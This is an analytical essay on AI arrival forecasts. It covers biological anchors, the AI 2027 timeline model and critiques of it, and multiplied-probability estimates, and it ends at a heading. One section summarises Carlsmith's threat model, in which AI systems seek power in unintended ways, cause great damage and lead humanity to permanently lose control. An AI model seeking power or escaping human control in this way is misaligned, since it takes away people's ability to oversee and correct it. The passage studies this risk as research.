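Evidence beyond elapsed time can still mislead. The 2021 forum post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* compared the two technologies on three points. The writer argued that physicists fully understood the laws governing fusion, that they agreed an existing blueprint would work, and that an international consortium had tens of billions of dollars to build it. For AGI, the writer argued that nobody agreed on the underlying rules, that the general view was that existing designs would fail at any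 scale, and that the largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars. The writer concluded that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away, and gave fusion less than an even chance of reaching "positive energy" by 2035, ITER's target date.

Several people disagreed in the comments. One argued that the experts' record mattered more, because fusion kept turning out harder than they expected while progress in AI often came more easily. The writer answered that people had been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century. Another commenter said that fusion's budget showed only its political success, and that ITER should be compared with everything AI researchers spent on hardware over a similar period, not with the cost of training one model. This commenter also denied that experts agreed tokamaks would ever supply useful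 energy. The writer replied that nearly everyone who had studied fusion thought a tokamak could pass a gain of 1, which is a much easier milestone than supplying useful energy.

A respondent also questioned whether a clear blueprint helps much in predicting timing. In the 1930s Hitler planned a network of railways with rails three metres apart, which required no major new technology, but nobody built it. Well-understood projects can fail because they cost too much or people stop wanting them, and a blueprint for a fusion reactor doesn't show that utilities will buy one.

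The points about AI have held up poorly since then. Developers got far more capable systems by scaling up existing designs, and they now spend far more than ITER costs. They also added new training methods, and AGI in Davidson's sense hasn't arrived, so it may still be true that scale alone would not have been enough. But a lack of theory did not hold AI back as the writer expected, because developers could find out what worked by building it.

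The writer was right to doubt ITER's schedule, which has since slipped by four years. Whether any fusion machine has reached "positive energy" depends on which measure of gain is used. The National Ignition Facility passed a scientific gain of 1 about a year after the post, but no machine has yet produced more electricity than it used.

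## Estimates of AI arrival built from computing power

An estimate based only on elapsed time leaves out how much work remains. Developers can measure one part of that work, the computation used to train an AI system. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer would be able to afford it. The report's median date was about 2050. Forecasters call the method biological anchors, because Cotra based the estimates of the computation needed on brains and evolution.

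### From brains to a date

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how many transformative AI would take, so Cotra used several comparisons:

- The lowest figure is the computation that a human brain performs while its owner grows up.
- Several middle figures start from an artificial neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra estimated how much training it would need, which depends on how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well. Cotra tried values from seconds to years.
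- Another middle figure assumes that the network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- The highest figure is the computation in all the animal brains that ever lived. Cotra counted only nematodes, a kind of tiny worm, because all other animals together added too little to matter.

Cotra spread 90% of the probability over these comparisons and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

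The next step was to forecast hardware prices, spending and algorithms. A better algorithm trains the same system with fewer operations, so forecasters combine all three into effective computation, which is the number of operations a developer can afford multiplied by the gain in efficiency since 2020. The probability for any year is then

P(transformative AI by year y) = P(computation needed ≤ effective computation affordable in year y)

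Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) puts Cotra's expected growth in effective computation at about 3.6 times a year, and the actual growth at 10.7 times. To see how the method works with round numbers, suppose effective computation starts at 10²³ operations in 2020, grows at one of these rates until 2035, and then only doubles each year because budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. The weights below are illustrative and aren't Cotra's.

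| Operations needed | Weight | Running total | Affordable at 3.6× a year | Affordable at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 15% | 15% | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10³² | 20% | 35% | 2037 | 2029 |
| 10³⁵ | 25% | 60% | 2047 | 2032 |
| 10³⁸ | 20% | 80% | 2057 | 2035 |
| 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% | 2067 | 2044 |
| more | 10% | 100% | later or never | later or never |

The running total passes 50% in the row for 10³⁵, so the median is 2047 with the slower growth and 2032 with the faster.

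The strange biological comparisons affect the forecast less than one would expect. If every figure in the first column were ten times too low, the median would move only from 2047 to 2050. Astral Codex Ten found much the same in Cotra's model, where dropping every comparison except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low figures roughly cancel out.

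### The input that was wrong

Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices, and so roughly predicted the huge data centres of the following years. Cotra did not account for developers training each model for longer. The biggest error was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%, a tripling. In the worked example, changing only this input moves the median from 2047 to 2033.

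Cotra had relied mainly on OpenAI's image-recognition measurement, which Davidson also used. It found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers could improve a narrow test directly, while transformative AI might need progress on several problems at once. Later research suggested a faster rate instead, because image recognition was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, and harder tasks had more room for improvement.

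Using 68% in the worked example gives a median of 2042. So about five of the fourteen years come from Cotra's adjustment, and the other nine from a measurement that didn't represent frontier AI. Cotra had warned that this was the least-researched input.

Several critics came close to finding the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned algorithms briefly after concentrating on hardware. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster, and objected that Cotra had used single values for key inputs that needed ranges. This made the model overconfident. In the worked example, a forecaster who thought the two growth rates equally likely would give about a 38% chance by 2032, compared with 15% from the slower rate alone. Cotra's published model gave less than a 10%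 chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of February 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted estimates based on computing power and expected a new kind of AI to make them irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten judged in February 2026 that this hadn't happened. But Yudkowsky also argued that if existing AI methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner, so transformative AI was likely to arrive before 2050 either way, and that argument has held up well.

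*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) shortened the forecast made two years earlier. It gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The reasons for the shorter forecast included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress. Possible regulation and the size of the investment needed were reasons to expect a later arrival. These figures imply an annual hazard of about 4% in the early 2030s, 6% in the late 2030s and 2% in the 2040s.

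A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra made about five changes to the model in 2022, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The changes moved Cotra's forecast ten years in the right direction without directly correcting the input that had caused most of the error.

### Letting AI speed up its own research

In 2023 Davidson published a model that kept Cotra's framework but let AI take over a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips. Better AI speeds up this research, which produces better AI sooner. This feedback moved the median estimate from 2053 to 2043.

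Cotra's date looked too late by early 2026 because the growth rates behind it were too low, not because of feedback from AI speeding up research, which had barely begun. Davidson had used similar rates. When John Crox put measured growth into Davidson's model in 2025, the median was 2030.

Forecasters have extrapolated AI's "time horizon" as well as computing power. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which an AI succeeds a fixed share of the time, such as 80%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used this measure in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The scenario's timeline model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding work that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

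### A curve that always reaches infinity

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), went through this model and its code. The forecasters had given roughly 40% of the probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, so n doublings take

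4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The total time for n doublings approaches 45 months as n grows. The first ten doublings, from 15 minutes to 256 hours, take 29 months, and the next ten take another ten months. The infinitely many doublings after that take the remaining five and a half months. AI would therefore reach an infinite time horizon around the start of 2029, and the date would be the same if the starting horizon were a nanosecond.

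The curve makes some important disagreements almost irrelevant. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the horizon needed for a superhuman coder at ten years, and another, Nikola Jurkovic, put it at 1.5 months. Their figures differ by a factor of 80, but the curve rises from the lower to the higher in about eight months. The 10% figure matters much more. At 5%, the curve reaches infinity in 90 months, and at 20%, in less than two years. The forecasters gave no uncertainty range for this number.

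titotal had several other objections:

- **The research speed-up.** Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own guess was 3–30%.
- **An unused calculation.** The write-up fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the code never used the result. The forecasters typed in their own dates, which were quite different.
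- **The choice of curve.** titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the same data. Depending on the curve, a superhuman coder was less than a year away, about ten years away, or never coming.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project accepted in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the speed-up problem was a bug. The team had meant to interpolate only the extra speed that AI provides, but the code interpolated total speed. Halfway between a speed of 1.1 today and 8.5 at the superhuman coder, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, when it should have given 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Fixing this made the median nine months later. With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about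 55% to 30%.

The team still defended the curve. They argued that the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential, because an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by METR's definition. They also thought that starting from a nanosecond was an unfair test, because a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. That is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't establish that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In December the team's median estimate of that reduction was 8%. If the starting doubling time is left unchanged, using 8% instead of 10% means the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months instead of 45.

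The team liked the six curves and said the section would have fit on their own blog. They disagreed with titotal mostly about what to do with such an uncertain model. titotal thought nobody should base life decisions on it and recommended plans that work however AI develops. The team answered that people deciding whether to go to law school, for example, have to guess when AGI will arrive anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

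### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025, returned to effective computation. It used time horizons to estimate how much effective computation would be needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. It then simulated how automation would speed up further research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

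Their forecasts changed sharply in November. METR had studied the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that its models' combined score on a set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that different assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

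Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This assumes that AI was responsible for 80% of a 90% acceleration (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). If AI were responsible for only half of the acceleration, the figure would be 1.45. Even in the team's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, there was less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

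Everyone on the team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median was February 2027.

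These methods agree quite well, but they are not independent. Several use Anthropic's own data or its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. The February date also comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and the team is still trying to find out why the model was wrong. If the model left out something important, the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons.

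In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and in a debate that Patel hosted later that month he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, had also expected the events it describes to come much later. The company argued that real-world experiments take weeks, months or years, and that researchers need a lot of context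 about their organisation and colleagues. METR's estimate weakens this argument for AI research, because the measured acceleration happened with those obstacles in place. The estimate is weaker evidence about other work, since most of METR's tests had clear goals and checkable answers.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | transformative AI | about 2040 |
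| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| *AI 2027* model with Lifland's inputs, April 2025 | superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same model, corrected | superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | full automation | 2040 |

### Good updating or a change of mood

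Some of these changes look bigger than they were. In January 2026 the Guardian and other newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared the team's old most likely year with a new median. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median comes well after the most likely year, so this comparison would suggest a delay even if nobody had changed their mind.

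A forecaster who learned of METR's estimate and changed nothing would be ignoring evidence, so frequent revision can be reasonable. But coherent forecasters can't expect to revise a probability in a particular direction. Someone who says 30% today and expects to say 50% next year should say 50% now. Cotra's moves towards earlier dates are therefore slightly suspicious if anyone could have predicted them. The AI Futures Project's revisions are less open to this concern because they have gone in both directions.

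There is also a limit on how much a probability should move. For a probability p, p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, and is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in p should on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p). Lifland's model went from 55% to 30% for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Suppose the November evidence raised that to 60%. The squared changes would add up to 0.0625 + 0.09, or about 0.15, while p(1 − p) would have fallen only from 0.248 to 0.24. The forecast would have moved a great deal without becoming much more certain. Either overreaction or one surprising piece of evidence could produce this pattern, and the first change was a repair to the model, so it would take many such series to tell whether the forecaster was overreacting.

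Mood plays some part in these estimates. Cotra wrote that the original probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" depending on the day and the framing of the question. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because a new AI model impressed him enough that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At the doubling times METR has measured, 3.5 to 7 months, that cut accounts for roughly six to eleven months of the change. He may have been right to make it, but the new date partly reflects an impression he entered into the forecasting model by hand.

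The November revision is better grounded, because the team had published a probability for the size of the speed-up before an outside organisation estimated it, and then admitted that its model had done badly. Forecasters could separate the effect of evidence from that of mood in every revision by running the old model unchanged with the new data added and publishing that result beside the revised one. Any difference between the two would come from changes to the model or its settings.

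Grading short-term predictions is another way to test forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. A critic on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that much of the 65% came from test scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of research was only 17% of what Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted. By November, the team thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution to research grew very fast during 2026, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

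Some of the larger disagreements will be settled soon. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. By the end of 2028 it should also be clear whether AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Erdil's 20% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for a year earlier, would score 0.25 either way.

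## The 0.4% estimate for transformative AI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) assigned probabilities to ten requirements for transformative AI, multiplied them together and got 0.4%. The requirements include AI affordable enough to replace people, usable robot bodies and no delay from war. Forecasts based on computing power concentrate on when developers could train a capable enough AI.

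They wrote the paper for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had done doctoral research on new kinds of transistor and placed well in several forecasting competitions. Neither was sceptical of AI in general, and they gave the same event a 41% chance by 2100.

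### What would count

The contest defined AGI as AI that developers can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at about the cost of a person. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems working at large scale by 2043, for at most $25 an hour. That price must cover the computation, a share of the training cost and, for physical jobs, a robot body. The limit is fairly generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less.

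An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would fail this test, and so would one that did all the world's office work but couldn't do physical jobs such as cleaning. Either might still be transformative under Karnofsky's looser definition.

Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
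| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies build enough chips and power stations | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too much delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI systems don't cause or advise too much delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't cause too much delay | 70% | 0.47% |
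| Pandemics don't cause too much delay | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression doesn't cause too much delay | 95% | 0.40% |

The multiplication is correct, and the strict definition is a large part of why the result is low. A forecast of human-level AI at any price and without a body could omit the steps for cost and robots, which would raise the result to about 4%. Also omitting the step for chips and power would raise it to 9%, close to the judges' lowest figure.

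### How they got 16% for cost

The cost step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. That is about 100,000 times Cotra's starting figure, because they thought a real neuron does as much computation as about a thousand artificial ones and either fires or stays silent about a hundred times a second. On that estimate, matching a brain in 2023 would have taken 100,000 to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, an hour of human-level work would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million.

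Two things could bring the price down to $25. AI might need much less computation than a brain, or chips might become much cheaper for the work they do. They gave each a probability distribution:

- **Computation needed.** Ten bands get 10% each, running from less than 1/100,000 of a brain to more than 100,000 brains.
- **Computation per dollar by 2043.** No improvement gets 2%, a tenfold improvement 50%, a hundredfold improvement 40%, a thousandfold improvement 6%, and anything larger 2%.

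They then multiplied the two probabilities in each pair and added up the results for the pairs in which the AI would cost less than $25 an hour. For example, an AI that needs about 1/10,000 of a brain's computation and runs on chips that are a hundred times better would cost about $2.50 an hour. The probability of this pair is 10% × 40%, or 4%.

The successful pairs have a combined probability of 15.6%. The calculation counts pairs that cost almost exactly $25 as failures, and these have a combined probability of 9.8%. They would qualify under the definition of success used elsewhere in the paper, a cost reduction of at least five orders of magnitude. Counting them as successes would raise the step's probability to about 25% and the final estimate to 0.6%.

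The estimate of the brain's computation matters more, but even a large change to it leaves the forecast low. If the brain does a hundred times less computation than estimated, the probability of the cost step rises to about 36% and the final probability to 0.9%. Because the forecast multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, correcting any one of them is unlikely to make the result large.

### Small changes to every step

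Changing all the steps at once has a much greater effect. A product of 0.4% from ten steps corresponds to a typical step of about 58%. (This is the geometric mean, the single value that gives the same product when used ten times. The ordinary average of the ten figures is 64%.)

| Typical probability of each step | Product of ten steps |
|---|---|
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 63% | 1% |
| 79% | 10% |
| 93% | 50% |

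Someone who consistently gives 58% to steps that deserve 79% would make transformative AI by 2043 look 25 times less likely than it is. Few people can tell by introspection which of those two probabilities a belief about robots in 2043 deserves.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a high estimate is hard to reach. Even if every software and political step is set to 100%, the remaining steps give 16% × 60% × 46%, or about 4%. They take this as support for their conclusion, but it could equally be a reason to distrust the method. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small answer.

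### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The forecaster divides the path to an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny one. This is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. But people find it hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, so they tend to give probabilities for a world much like today's.

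Suppose that there are two equally likely possibilities. In an easy world, each of ten steps has a 90% chance, and in a hard world each has a 25% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is would give every step 57.5%, the average. Multiplying ten of these gives 0.4%. The true chance is

½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 17%

Nearly all of the 17% comes from the easy world, which has a 50% probability and in which the chance of ten successes in a row is 35%.

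The forecaster wrongly used 57.5% for all ten steps, when it applies only to the first. Once the first step succeeds, the easy world becomes more likely than the hard one, so the probability rises to 76% for the second step. Each further success raises it again, to 85% for the third step, 89% for the fourth and about 90% for each of the rest. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives the correct 17%.

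Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss a 2015 forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50% chance each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived five stages would have been much stronger than Trump looked in 2015, so his chance of surviving the sixth would have been above 50%.

The steps to cheap AGI probably depend on one another in a similar way. Better algorithms need less computation, so AI is cheaper to run and companies have to build fewer chips. A very capable AI could also help engineers design robots.

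### Are the probabilities really conditional?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this objection and denied making the mistake. They wrote that they would have given much lower probabilities to building enough chips and power stations if they had not assumed progress in AI. They also assumed that progress would make some things worse, because governments would have more reason to regulate and countries that fell behind might go to war. To avoid missing routes to AGI, they tried to describe each step so generally that any route would have to include it.

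The paper uses the same framework to estimate the chance of transformative AI by 2100. Given the extra time, it assigns 85% to the algorithms step and 75% to the cost step and drops the learning step, which brings the product to 41%. This shows that the framework can give a high answer if its inputs are high, but not that the inputs for 2043 take full account of the steps before them.

For the chip step, the paper considers seven equally likely scenarios for the number of silicon wafers that AI would need, from under 100,000 to over a billion. (A wafer is the disc from which a factory cuts about fifty AI chips.) The paper puts the chance of building enough chips and power stations at 98% in the easiest scenarios and less than 1% in the hardest, with an average of 46%.

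By this point, however, the cost step has already succeeded. They wanted enough AI to do about a trillion hours of work a year, a tenth of the world's total. At $25 an hour, that work is worth $25 trillion. Even if all of it went on chips at $2.50 an hour, it would pay for only about 1.1 billion chips, or 23 million wafers. Three of the seven scenarios need 100 million wafers or more, which would make the AI too expensive to have passed the cost step. Averaging the other four gives 79% instead of 46%. (This assumes that chips become more powerful and keep their price, as their own calculation of chip numbers does.)

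The correction raises the final answer only to 0.7%, but it shows that a forecaster can know about the fallacy, try to avoid it and still commit it. The war step may have a similar problem. Most of its risk comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a world with massively expanded chip production would probably depend less on Taiwan. Sanders agreed that the estimated odds of this kind of delay might be too high.

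### Delays that add up

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to treating the steps as separate hurdles. He argued that war, slow training and expensive chips each make AGI harder to reach but not impossible, so the forecaster should add up the difficulties and ask whether the total is too great.

Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. If each follows a normal distribution, this gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, when the correct answer is 50%. A very good result on one quantity can make up for a bad result on another, just as better algorithms can make up for less computing power.

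If AGI would otherwise meet the definition in 2035, a four-year delay from a war and a two-year delay from a pandemic would still leave it ready in 2041, before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allowed for this by counting only delays long enough to miss the deadline. They gave a 40% chance to a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past 2042, for a combined 30% chance of failure. But the 75% depends on their belief that AGI would arrive only in the last few years before 2043. They advised anyone who expected it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of all the delay risks.

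The list also has five steps for events that could slow AI down and none for events that could speed it up. Another commenter tried adding three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs from an expensive AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting a world that is behind schedule back on course, the final estimate rises from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. These percentages are invented, but a forecast of 0.4% is justified only if there are good reasons to think that every such route is extremely unlikely. The paper gives good reasons for only some of them. For example, it makes a strong case that no new technology will replace silicon transistors in time.

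### Which steps each side wins

Christiano has the better argument on algorithms, learning and cost, because the three overlap. A 60% chance of having the algorithms is unclear unless the estimate specifies how much computing power they may use, since a poor algorithm can often do the job of a good one with enough computing power. The learning step has the same problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that an AI might need 20 to 30 years of practice to learn a skilled job, as a person does. Christiano replied that people learn most physical skills within ten years, and that developers can train thousands of copies in parallel and combine what they learn.

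Self-driving cars were important evidence for both sides. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed about thirty predictions of when they would arrive, most of them far too early, and concluded that AI lacked something fundamental. Christiano answered that their estimate of the brain's computation already explained the failures. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, even a system a thousand times more efficient than their lower estimate would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the cars had about 10¹⁴. By their figures, the cars had too little computing power to work, so the failures couldn't also be evidence of missing algorithms. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. They still need far more practice than a teenager learning to drive, but their success suggests that the estimate for the brain is a poor guide to how much computation a task needs.

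Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a stronger argument about robots. Christiano argued that a good enough AI could manage with existing robot bodies. Sanders replied that people around the world would gladly operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies hardly ever hire them to do it. Those robots would already be controlled by human-level intelligence, so the bodies themselves must be inadequate or too expensive.

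The 0.4% estimate also rightly accounts for the time an invention takes to spread, and for wars and regulation, which a forecast for a fixed date should include. Christiano accepted that the contest had chosen the definition, though he did not find it especially useful. Both sides said they disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI can do most research before it can do most jobs, it can work on the remaining steps itself, and the probability of each should be higher.

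### Carlsmith's six premises

Researchers have also multiplied probabilities to estimate how dangerous AI is. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on those before it:

1. Developers become able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best people at tasks such as research or strategy.
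2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power and cause great damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control.
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

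The product was about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%.

Six premises that multiply to 5% have a typical probability of 61%, close to the 58% for the ten premises behind the 0.4% estimate. The two forecasts concern different events and dates, so their totals don't have to agree, but most of the difference between 5% and 0.4% comes from having six premises instead of ten. Raising the typical premise from 61% to 68% would raise the 5% estimate to 10%.

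Outside reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same premises, and their overall estimates ranged from below 0.01% to above 75%. A typical premise would have a probability of about 22% at the low end of that range and 95% at the high end. Multiplying the premises turns a fourfold difference on each one into a difference of several thousandfold overall, so agreeing on the list of premises doesn't bring people much closer to agreeing on the risk.

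Carlsmith handled the danger of multiplying probabilities better in one respect, by regrouping the argument into three premises and getting about 5% again. This check is imperfect, because a person who remembers the first answer may choose numbers that reproduce it, but it would still be a useful test of the 0.4%. A forecaster could ask only whether AI will be able to do nearly all work for $25 an hour, and whether companies will have put it to work at scale by 2043. To get 0.4%, the forecaster would have to give each step a probability of about 6%, and few people would defend those numbers. Carlsmith also called the 5% "highly-unstable" and hoped that readers would use the premises to organise their disagreements.

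### The ten steps in late 2026

Progress since 2023 has affected the software steps most. The algorithm step isn't finished, because AI systems still make strange mistakes and there are still many jobs they can't do. But given how much research and programming they now do, 60% looks too low for that step.

The learning step looks largely complete for work on a computer. Developers train AI in months, using written records, simulated tasks and many parallel attempts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed similar methods as possible solutions but thought they were unlikely to work in time. The step is less certain for physical skills, because practice with real objects is slow and expensive.

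AI can already do many office tasks for much less than $25 an hour, using a tiny fraction of the 100,000 chips supposedly needed to match one brain. Hard tasks that keep an AI reasoning for hours can cost far more. Nobody knows what an AI that could do nearly everything would cost, because none exists, but the 16% estimate is now difficult to defend.

Chip production has also grown faster than they expected. In 2023 they described 50% annual growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue as "blistering", and revenue has since grown much faster. Electricity may be the tighter limit, because power stations and grid connections take years to build.

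The lack of capable robots remains a serious obstacle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that AI would need about 40 million new robots a year, each costing at most around $200,000 and lasting 20,000 hours. Manufacturers make only a tiny fraction of that, and no robot can yet do most manual jobs. Production would have to reach 40 million a year in the 16 years left before 2043, while Tesla took 13 years to go from its first car to making a million a year.

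No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development since 2023, and fewer years remain for one to do so before 2043. A war over Taiwan is still possible and would badly disrupt the supply of chips. Regulation may have become more likely to cause delay, because many more politicians and AI developers now want to slow the technology. There is little new evidence on whether AI systems would advise people to wait.

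The table shows what these changes could do to the product. The new figures are rough illustrations.

| Step | 2023 estimate | Illustration for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 95% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 90% |
| Cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 70% |
| Robots | 60% | 60% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 80% |
| No delay from regulation | 70% | 70% |
| No delay from AI systems | 90% | 90% |
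| No delay from war | 70% | 80% |
| No delay from pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No delay from depression | 95% | 97% |
| Product | 0.4% | 13% |

Even 13% may be too low, because the table keeps the original structure, which has no steps for events that speed up AI. If superhuman AI researchers arrive within a few years, as many forecasters now expect, they would have more than a decade to improve robots and factories before 2043. Raising the probability of the robot step to 85% for that reason would bring the overall estimate to 19%. A forecaster who expects governments to enforce a long pause could reasonably give an estimate well below 13%.

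The forecast can be scored at the start of 2043, or earlier if AI meets the definition before then. If no AI has met it by that date, forecasts of 0.4% and 13% will receive nearly the same Brier score. Their logarithmic scores will be 5.5 and 2.0 if one has.

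## Claims that a technology has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance

In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at "significantly less than" 0.1%, with more than 95% confidence. This is lower than the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached by multiplying probabilities for ten steps, a method Bouchard did not use. Bouchard thought it more likely that Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate in 2024, would run again in 2028 and win the US presidency. In a follow-up that November, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard suggested that the chance by the end of 2032 might be below one in 10,000, and later added a figure of less than 0.02% for the end of 2034.

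### Why Bouchard expects no AGI by 2032

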